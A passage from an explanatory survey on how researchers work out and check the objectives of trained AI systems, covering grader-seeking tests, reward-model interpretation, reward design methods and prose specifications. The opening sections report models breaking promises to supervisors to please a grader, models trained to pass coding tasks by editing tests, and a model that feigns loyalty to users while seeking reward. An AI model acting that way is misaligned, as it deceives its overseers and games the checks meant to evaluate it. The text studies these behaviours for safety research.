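In another test, on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then found that it could complete its task only by breaking the promise. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

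| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke its promise far less often in the second case, whereas a model loyal to the leadership would have broken it more often. A second test, about falsifying reports, gave a similar result.

The 87% is close to how often the late checkpoint broke its promise before it saw any documents. Learning that the grader rewards honesty therefore changed its behaviour a lot, while learning that the grader rewards finishing hardly changed it, perhaps because it already assumed that finishing was what the grader rewarded. Both sets of documents made the early checkpoint more honest, probably because they mention honesty so often, so the gap between the two rates is more informative than either rate alone.

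The method also gave the expected result for models that cheat. Redwood Research had trained two models on programming tasks that they learned to pass by editing the tests. On one choice of style, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, the gap rose from 2 points to 15. The documents didn't mention editing tests, so a narrow habit of editing them wouldn't explain why these models also changed their programming style to suit the grader.

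A small gap is harder to interpret because some models recognise that a conflict between grader and user is a test. In one transcript, a model reasons that it should side with users because graders will reward that, so it looks loyal to users while seeking reward. Højmark and colleagues teach models beliefs through documents instead of stating them in the prompt, partly to avoid this problem. They warn that more capable models may still notice that someone has altered their beliefs.

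A model may also fail to recall the documents while it works. The researchers had to revise their documents and training many times to get reliable results, and they say that finding no effect in a new model could just mean the set-up was poor. This could be why the attempt on Olmo 3 found no effect.

A large gap is limited evidence too. The o3 results come from one training run and mostly short tasks, and training on documents may change more than the intended belief. The gap also doesn't show why a model wants the grader's approval. It may value approval for its own sake, or seek it to avoid modification and protect some other goal.

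Evidence from inside a model could help with some of this. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that Claude Fable 5 internally distinguishes training environments by how easy they are to exploit. Anthropic's researchers also steered the model's activations away from its representation of the grader, a test that doesn't require the model to accept a false belief. The model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward.

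### Finding out what a reward model rewards

A reward model is easier to examine than an agent, because researchers can give it any input and read the score. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, also expect objectives to be simpler than the behaviour that achieves them. They illustrate this with an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a visitor being driven to the airport can't predict the turns but knows where the car will end up.

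Researchers trained a network to predict reward in a small grid, where an agent earns 1 for covering a goal block and 0 otherwise. The network received one picture from before each move and one from after. The researchers checked which pixels it relied on with a saliency map, which shows how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. The output depended little on the picture from before the move, although the true rule takes the block's location from that picture.

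The researchers guessed that the network predicted a reward of 1 whenever the picture showed no goal block, since the agent hides the block by standing on it. They tested this with pictures that would never occur in the original grid. The predicted reward was close to 1 when there was no block, and close to 0 when there were two blocks and the agent stood on one of them. The network had learned something like "no goal block in view", much as the cleaning robot's camera reward means "no mess in view".

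This reward still trained good agents in a grid with two blocks. It was slightly negative until the agent reached a block and about 0 afterwards, so reaching a block still earned the most reward. It would fail badly if the grid contained an object that made every block disappear, because the agent would go straight to that object.

In the Atari game Seaquest, a similar network relied mainly on the score display. When the researchers hid the score, the predicted rewards became much noisier. An agent trained on these noisier rewards still scored 540, compared with 934 for an agent trained on the true reward. Michaud and colleagues conclude that a saliency map can show when a reward will change but not whether the change will affect behaviour.

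Their method also depends on a person making a good guess. Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, automate the guessing for reward models that score text. They assume that a weighted combination of a few objectives in plain language, such as "be concise", can approximate the scores. Their system, Obj-Disco, needs a series of checkpoints from a language model's training on the reward, and builds up its list one objective at a time:

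1. Find prompts where the current list does worst at predicting the reward model's scores.
2. Show another language model how the answers to those prompts changed during training, and ask it to describe the trend.
3. Choose the description that most improves the predictions.
4. Keep it if several other language models can apply it consistently and the trained model's score on it changes smoothly from checkpoint to checkpoint.

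A list of recovered objectives can sound convincing even if those objectives didn't drive the training. To test this, Chen and colleagues train a new model on the recovered objectives alone and score its answers with the original reward. In every setting they tried, the new model scored more than 90% as high as the model trained on the original reward. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because training on the recovered objectives produced the behaviour.

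The match doesn't prove that the two rewards have the same content. Gleave and colleagues' objection to judging a reward by the policy it trains applies here too. The match was also weaker when people judged it. Chen and colleagues showed participants an answer from the original model and asked which of four other models' answers was most like it. Participants picked the model trained on Obj-Disco's list 36% of the time, more often than any other, but guessing would give 25%.

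Obj-Disco can find incentives that nobody intended. It found a misaligned objective in 20 of 34 trials (59%) on a reward model for helpfulness, including one to "increase permissiveness in discussing illegal or unethical acts". Checking a fixed list of 15 objectives found a problem in 44% of trials, and asking a language model to describe the changes found none. But Obj-Disco missed the problem in the other 14 trials, so when it finds no misaligned objective, that is only weak evidence that a reward is safe. It also takes a lot of computing and relies on language models as judges, which have their own biases.

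### Reading goals as attitudes to propositions

Finding that a network represents cheese, graders or illegal acts doesn't show what its objective is concerning them. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers argues that researchers should try to find a system's propositional attitudes, such as the belief or desire that a room is clean. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active in a network, it may be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". If it represents that a war has started, that could be a belief or a goal.

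Chalmers's long-term aim is "thought logging", a system that would list another system's attitudes as they change. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, a judgement that a certain queen move has an 80% chance of leading to a win, and then the goal of making that move.

One objection is that AI systems have no minds and so no beliefs or desires. Chalmers replies that the project needs only a broader kind of attitude that doesn't require a mind and that even a thermostat can have.

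Existing methods provide parts of such a log, since probes can recover some whole propositions. In a network trained on the board game Othello, researchers have decoded whether a particular square holds a black piece. When they changed the relevant activations to indicate a white piece, the network produced moves that suited a board with a white piece on that square. Other researchers have worked out which name a language model links to which country, and so recovered propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy".

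Goals are harder to probe for than black pieces. To train a probe for black pieces, researchers need thousands of positions where they know whether a black piece is there. To train a probe for goals, they would need many examples where they already knew the system's goal, which is what they are trying to find out. They could train models to have known goals, as Højmark and colleagues did, but a probe that worked on those goals might not work on goals that arose by themselves.

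Asking the system to report its own goals would avoid this. Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, but Chalmers notes that this reasoning often misstates why a model gave its answer and probably leaves out many of its attitudes.

A full log would also require a theory of what gives an internal state its content. Chalmers divides the main ideas into those based on information (what a state correlates with) and those based on use (what it causes). Probes rely on information and interventions rely on use, though many theories now combine the two. For desires, the basic principle of use is much the same as in Whyte's success semantics, and it is circular in the same way.

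Knowing every number in the network might still not be enough to write the log, because on many theories what a state represents depends partly on the system's surroundings or history. Some of what the network represents may also have no name in any human language, and Chalmers suggests that recording it could require new notation.

Chalmers expects the work to take decades and hopes that studying AI systems will improve the theories. For now, people who hold different theories could attribute different goals to the same network. A follower of Millikan with complete records of the CoinRun agent might log its goal as getting the coin, while a follower of Neander with the same records might log it as reaching the end of the level.

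## How engineers judge whether a specified objective is the intended one

STARC and similar distances measure how far a reward function is from the true one, so engineers need the true one to use them. The designers of a cleaning robot have no such function, only an instruction in words, some examples of behaviour they like or dislike, and an ability to recognise certain mistakes. Every practical test therefore uses a substitute for the intended objective, such as people's rankings of a few video clips, and can miss whatever the substitute leaves out.

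### Trial and error

Most designers write a reward, train a policy on it, watch what the policy does, and change the reward if they don't like the behavior. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 experts and found that 92% had designed their most recent reward this way. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports the same method in all eight driving projects whose researchers described their process.

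Booth and colleagues studied the consequences in a small grid game called Hungry Thirsty, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The goal is to maximize the number of steps when the agent isn't hungry. A reward function for this game assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Because the goal is a simple count, the researchers could check every reward function against it, which designers normally can't do.

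One study trained agents on 5,196 rewards, ranked the rewards by how well the agents did, then changed one setting and repeated the process. The rankings for discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07. Changing the learning algorithm usually had a similar effect, even among 107 rewards whose optimal policies were all correct in the easier layouts. So a designer who adjusts a reward until it works may be fitting it to one algorithm and its settings.

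The researchers also gave 30 experts an hour each to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for the game. In 53% of cases, the reward had the wrong optimal policy in at least one layout. The main cause was that people scored each state by how good it seemed, and forgot that the agent adds the scores up. One participant reasoned that it is best to be neither hungry nor thirsty and worst to be both, and chose these numbers:

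| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| **Hungry** | −1 | 0.3 |
| **Not hungry** | −0.35 | 1 |

Under this reward, the best policy is to stand at the water and drink forever. The agent stays hungry but receives 0.3 at nearly every step. If it went to get food, it would eventually have to walk back to the water, receiving −1 at each step.

Watching a trained agent doesn't reliably reveal such mistakes. When the food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the submitted rewards were valid, compared with only 47% when they were in opposite corners. Participants also abandoned good rewards. One tried a reward that scored about 138,000 with DDQN, a standard algorithm, but submitted another that scored about 1,000 with the same algorithm.

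A designer who chooses a reward by trial and error checks only whether the results are good enough in the cases they happen to watch. This can't reveal mistakes that make no difference in those cases, and the designer may replace a correct reward because the chosen algorithm can't learn from it.

### Comparing rankings of behaviour

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proposed a test that involves no training. People rank some sample trajectories, the engineer ranks the same trajectories by their total reward, and a formula measures how well the two rankings agree. They call the result the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, or TAC:

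TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs that tie only under the reward, and Y is the number that tie only in people's ranking. A TAC of 1 means the rankings are identical, and a TAC of −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

Suppose a family watches four clips of a cleaning robot. In clip A it cleans the whole house, in B only the ground floor, and in C nothing. In D it cleans the whole house but breaks a vase. The family ranks them A, B, C, D. The reward gives 10 for the whole house, 6 for the ground floor and 0 for nothing, minus a penalty for the vase. The four clips make six pairs:

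| Penalty for the vase | Reward for D | Pairs in the same order | Pairs in opposite orders | Ties | TAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 15 | −5 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The designer can see that a penalty of 5 is better than 2 but still too small, without training a robot on either. Muslimani and colleagues also prove that potential shaping and positive scaling don't change the score, provided the trajectories have the same distribution of starting states.

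Any penalty above 10 gets a perfect score here, so these clips don't show whether the designer should use 11 or 1,000. The choice matters when outcomes are uncertain. In an example from the 2025 paper, a reward gives 10 for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. This ranks the three outcomes in the obvious order, but it also ranks a drive with a 10% chance of crashing, which averages 4, above staying parked. Few passengers would choose that drive. The method allows people to rank gambles like this alongside single trajectories, and a designer who leaves them out may not notice the problem.

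TAC measures agreement on samples. It says nothing about behaviour unlike anything in the samples, and a robot in training may well find some.

### The 2026 user study

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, tested whether the score helps people design rewards. They recruited 11 practitioners, all with a master's degree or a doctorate, to adjust the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a craft must land between two flags. One of the researchers acted as a domain expert and picked the better clip in each of 148 pairs. Each participant watched 15 of these pairs to learn what the expert wanted.

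After every change to the weights, all participants saw the total reward of each clip, so they could check which pairs the reward ranked correctly. Six of them also saw the TAC. The researchers then trained agents on each participant's final reward and counted how often the craft landed on the pad.

| | With TAC (6 people) | Without TAC (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Landings on the pad | 63% | 20% |
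| Standard error | 18 points | 20 points |
| Average number of weight changes | 44 | 50 |

Participants who saw the score also reported a workload about 30% lower. The difference in landings was statistically significant, but the groups were so small that one or two more people could have changed the result. An average of 20% with a standard error of 20 points would result if one person's reward worked nearly every time and the other four people's almost never did.

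The task was also easier than most in that the researchers supplied the eight terms and assumed these were enough to express the goal, so nobody could go wrong by leaving something out.

### Agreement as a training loss

Changing weights 44 times is laborious, so Muslimani and colleagues also used the score to train reward models. An algorithm can't easily improve a count of pairs, because a small change in the weights usually leaves the count the same. Their version, Soft-TAC, replaces the count with a smooth function. If people preferred the first clip of a pair, the pair contributes

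tanh(α(G₁ − G₂))

where G₁ and G₂ are the total rewards of the two clips and α controls how sharply the function responds to the difference between them. The function tanh runs from −1 to 1. The loss is 1 minus the average over all pairs.

Soft-TAC penalizes mistakes differently from the usual loss for reward models. Suppose a model scores the preferred clip 3 points below the other one. The usual penalty is 3.05, and it rises to 6.00 if the gap grows to 6 points. With α at 1, the Soft-TAC penalty is about 2 in both cases. Because the penalty levels off as the gap grows, an answer given by pressing the wrong button soon has little effect on training.

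In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, the researchers learned a single weight for progress along the track from comparisons that favoured faster laps. With the usual loss, the pairs that the model couldn't fit cancelled out the rest, and the weight settled at 0.5. Soft-TAC raised it to 7.0, and the resulting agents averaged 271 seconds a lap instead of 278. In Lunar Lander, agents trained on rewards learned with Soft-TAC landed on the pad 70% of the time, compared with 50% for the usual loss, but that difference could be due to chance. Agents trained on the simulator's own reward landed there 100% of the time.

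Muslimani and colleagues prove that if the labels contain no mistakes and α is very large, the rewards that minimise the loss are exactly the ones that order every labelled pair correctly. They call these rewards "human-aligned", though the proof covers only the pairs that people labelled. Tolerating noise may also lead the algorithm to ignore correct labels. For example, if a phone is on the floor in only a few of a family's clips, the algorithm could treat the family's choices in those clips as mistakes.

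### The written reward as evidence

Designers write a reward with certain situations in mind, and it is a better guide to their wishes in those situations than elsewhere. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, built this idea into the robot. Their robot treats the written reward as evidence about the true one, much as de Font-Reaulx later treated a reward signal as evidence of value. It assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the environment they were thinking of:

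P(written reward, given the true reward) ∝ e^(βV)

Here V is the average true value of the behaviour that the written reward produces in that environment, and β is the robot's assumption about how good designers are at writing rewards.

Suppose the written reward gives a point for each object the robot removes from the floor. The family might want an empty floor, so that removing a phone is worth 1, or they might want only the rubbish gone, so that removing one is worth −10. The robot initially assigns equal probability to the two. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that the designer could have written only this reward or one under which the robot leaves phones alone, and that β is 0.5.

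If there was a phone in the training house, a designer who wanted an empty floor would have written this reward 62% of the time, compared with less than 1% for a designer who wanted to keep phones. The robot can therefore put the probability that the family wants the floor empty at about 99%. But if the training house had no phone, both rewards would have produced the same behaviour there, so the designer's choice is not evidence for either goal and the probability stays at 50%.

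The robot then plans cautiously, scoring each plan by the worst reward that is still plausible. Since removing the phone might lower the reward by 10, the robot leaves it alone.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design in a simulated world of grass, dirt and targets. They wrote rewards for maps without lava, then put lava on 5% of the squares. A robot that took the written reward literally drove straight through the lava, while one that used inverse reward design usually avoided it, even when it had no label for lava. Both robots did worse when the reward relied on a classifier that sorted every square into one of the familiar types. The classifier sometimes mistook lava for a target, which led the literal robot into it. The other robot did worse because inverse reward design had to infer the true reward from behaviour planned on the classifier's labels, which aren't a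 simple weighted sum of the robot's observations.

The researchers point out that such a robot also avoids good surprises, such as a pot of gold. They assumed that the true reward is a weighted sum of features the robot can observe, and they did not test the method with human designers. Booth and colleagues' experiment gives the method some support, since many participants' rewards worked in the easy layouts but failed in the hard ones.

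Inverse reward design requires only that the specified reward produce good enough results in the situations the designer considered, and treats everything beyond them as uncertain. It cannot correct for a designer who consistently misjudges even the familiar situations, because the robot would treat the error as good evidence of what the designer wants.

Designers can also reduce the uncertainty by considering more situations. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a method that proposes new test environments likely to expose a bad reward, so the designer can revise it before deployment. In a driving simulation, one of these environments was a road with only two other cars, where the reward led the vehicle to crash. A search for difficult-looking roads would probably have missed it. The researchers simulated the designer, though, so the experiment doesn't show how well a person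 would respond to such cases.

### Deriving a reward from stated objectives

Designers could avoid some of these repairs by working out what they want before writing a reward function. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, August 2026) sets out a three-step procedure for this.

The first step is to list objectives and keep asking why each one matters. People want a self-driving car to avoid traffic because they want to save time, and to avoid tolls because they want to save money. For each basic objective, the designer chooses something measurable, such as the trip's length in seconds. Some measures are less direct. Shi and Knox suggest peak acceleration as a measure for collisions, but a car that brakes hard to avoid a child also has a high peak acceleration.

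The second step removes redundant measures using a diagram of what causes what. A measure is covered if it is in the reward or if all of its direct causes are covered. If scratched furniture and broken vases both result only from the robot bumping into things, a single term for bumps covers both. An algorithm finds the set of terms that covers everything the designer cares about and takes the least effort to specify. The result depends on the diagram's accuracy. If the diagram omits that the robot can also break a vase by dropping it, the algorithm may wrongly treat a term for bumps as enough.

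In the third step, engineers find the weights by asking hypothetical questions. Suppose the reward is the number of rooms cleaned minus v for each broken vase, where v is between 0 and 100. The engineers might first ask whether the family would sacrifice a vase to have 50 more rooms cleaned. If the family says no, v is above 50, and the engineers next ask about 75 rooms. Seven questions narrow v to a range of less than 1. When there are several weights, each question cuts the region of possible weights through its middle, and the number of questions grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights.

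The result is a region of weights that all fit every answer. This region seems to describe what the designer knows more accurately than a single set of weights would. If two reward functions from the region lead to different behaviour, the designer has found a choice between behaviours that the answers don't settle.

The procedure aims to rank all trajectories exactly as the person would. The reward functions in the region come closer to that ranking as the region shrinks, provided that the person's preferences are a weighted sum of the chosen measures. Answers about the weights cannot show that an objective is missing from the list or that a measure is poor.

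A wrong answer is also hard to detect. Each question concerns only the weights that remain, so the answers can never contradict each other, which Shi and Knox count as an advantage. But if the family mistakenly says yes to the first question, the method discards every value of v above 50, and no later question covers them. The only sign of the mistake might be that all the later answers push v up towards 50. Shi and Knox report no experiments, so it isn't yet clear how reliably people can answer questions about one vase and 50 rooms.

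### Checks on trained behaviour

However designers arrive at a reward, they can judge the trained policy by a measure that wasn't used to train it. Robotics benchmarks often supply one, such as whether an object ended up in the right place. But these measures are proxies too, and people don't always agree with them.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which language models write and revise reward functions. Two of its authors watched videos of the resulting policies and rated how fully each robot had completed its task. Their ratings correlated at 0.78 with the benchmark's scores on Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks. The correlation was only 0.36 on Assistax, where robots help patients, and 0.26 on HumanoidBench, where humanoid robots walk and handle objects. One robot did well on an Assistax task, scratching a patient's itch, but at one point it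 pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

The researchers also deliberately looked for loopholes. In the HumanoidBench walking and crawling tasks, nine of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the available reward, and the raters found all nine unnatural. To check whether the training algorithm was to blame, the researchers wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped facing backwards and one that rocked in place. These earned about as much, which shows that the mismatch lies in the reward itself. Even when a search finds no loophole, one may still exist that nobody thought of.

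People can't watch every policy, so some systems give the job to a model. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, built a system called RDA around a vision-language model, which can interpret both images and text:

1. The model splits a written instruction into subtasks and writes several candidate reward functions as code.
2. The system trains a policy on each candidate and records videos of what it does.
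3. The model scores each subtask from the videos and explains what went wrong.
4. The system keeps the best candidate, and the model revises the subtasks and the code.

In one task, a humanoid robot had to push a package to a target with its hands. Under an early policy, it leaned on the package with its torso instead. The policy always succeeded by the benchmark's measure, but a model that rated how well the behaviour followed the instruction gave it only 0.30 out of 1. RDA detected the weak hand contact and changed the code so that moving the package earned no reward unless both hands were touching it. After further revisions, the model's score reached 0.68.

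Lee and colleagues compared RDA with Eureka, an earlier system that revises rewards using numbers alone. On four HumanoidBench tasks, RDA averaged 0.70 for following instructions, compared with 0.47 for Eureka, although Eureka completed the tasks slightly more often. On simpler tabletop tasks, the two systems had similar results.

The judge decides from a video whether the behaviour satisfies the instruction well enough. It can miss anything the camera doesn't show, such as the force on a patient's arm. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports that RDA was less consistent on Assistax and HumanoidBench, and suggests this as the reason. Only by watching the clips themselves did the researchers discover that a model had been scoring some in which the camera angle hid the outcome. In Lee and colleagues' own evaluation, one OpenAI model guided the revisions and another graded the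 final behaviour, so the evaluation would have missed any problem that neither model could detect.

### When training amplifies a rare error

A reward model can be right on average and still steer training towards a particular mistake. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The reward came from Robometer, a reward model that scores a robot's behaviour from camera images and a written instruction.

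Before this training, the robot opened the right drawer 17% of the time and the wrong one 14% of the time. In most of the other attempts it achieved very little. Robometer seemed trustworthy by the usual check, scoring a random success above a random failure 85% of the time. Training on its scores raised the success rate by 10 percentage points, but it also raised the rate of opening the wrong drawer by 11 points, to 25%. Training on the simulator's own record of success instead raised the success rate by 14 points and hardly changed the rate of wrong-drawer failures.

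The 85% is an average over two kinds of failure. Robometer ranked successes above the common failures, in which little happened, more than 90% of the time. It ranked successes above attempts that opened the wrong drawer only 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. Few attempts failed this way, so they had little effect on the average.

Training amplified them because they scored far above the robot's average attempt. When training includes a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, the best policy multiplies the starting probability of each attempt by e^(r/β), where r is its reward and β is the weight of the penalty, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Here is a rough calculation with β at 0.5, treating every attempt of a given kind as having the average score for that kind:

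| Outcome | Share before training | Average Robometer score | Predicted share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right drawer | 17% | 0.64 | 30% |
| Wrong drawer | 14% | 0.61 | 23% |
| Other failure | 69% | 0.18 | 47% |

Robometer scores the right drawer slightly higher than the wrong one, but both are well above the average of 0.32, so both become more common at the expense of the other failures. Ranking accuracy can't reveal this because it ignores the size of the gaps between scores.

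Luo and colleagues turned the explanation into a check that can be run before training. People let the starting policy make a few hundred attempts, label the outcomes, and see whether the wrong-object attempts score higher than the attempts they would replace. The check was right in all nine of their studies, and in seven the researchers made the prediction before training. In one version of a cube-stacking task, it correctly predicted that the robot would come to stack the wrong cube, an outcome that rose from 20% of attempts to 69%.

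To correct this, they put every object that the instruction didn't mention back in its original place in the simulator after each attempt, rendered the images again, and scored the new images with Robometer. Opening the wrong drawer then didn't raise the score. On a real robot, policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 11% of trials, compared with 24% for policies trained on the ordinary Robometer scores. Both groups of policies succeeded about equally often.

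In this check, engineers look at average scores for a kind of failure that someone has already identified. Luo and colleagues suspected the robot might act on the wrong object, so they counted those cases. If the robot had instead opened the right drawer and crushed what was inside, that would have counted as a success under their labels.

### Objectives written in prose

Companies that train language models also describe what they want in ordinary language. OpenAI does this publicly in its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. In October 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation. Models should serve what people value, within firm boundaries set by OpenAI, and treat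 instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value.

This approach treats an instruction as evidence of what someone wants, just as inverse reward design treats a written reward. A household robot following the same principle would hesitate to clear away a half-finished jigsaw, even if the family had told it to clear the floor. OpenAI also removed much of the document's detailed guidance on style, reasoning that more capable models need to use judgement in cases the instructions don't cover.

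Prose can express things that a weighted sum can't, and it can leave undecided questions open. But reinforcement learning needs numbers, so a person or a model has to judge answers against the text, and those judgements become the specified reward. Robometer was also given its instruction in plain words, but when Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, it still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one. It had evidently registered that the task was to open a drawer, but not which drawer.

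A company can test a prose specification by asking several people whether sample answers comply with it. This measures how much the judges agree on those samples. It won't reveal a misreading they all share, or a gap between the text and what its writers meant, because the judges have only the text. Disagreement between careful judges can be more informative than agreement, since it may point to a case where the wording is unclear or the writers never decided what they wanted. Even perfect compliance wouldn't show that a model has adopted the document's values as its own objective. Showing that requires tests of the model itself.
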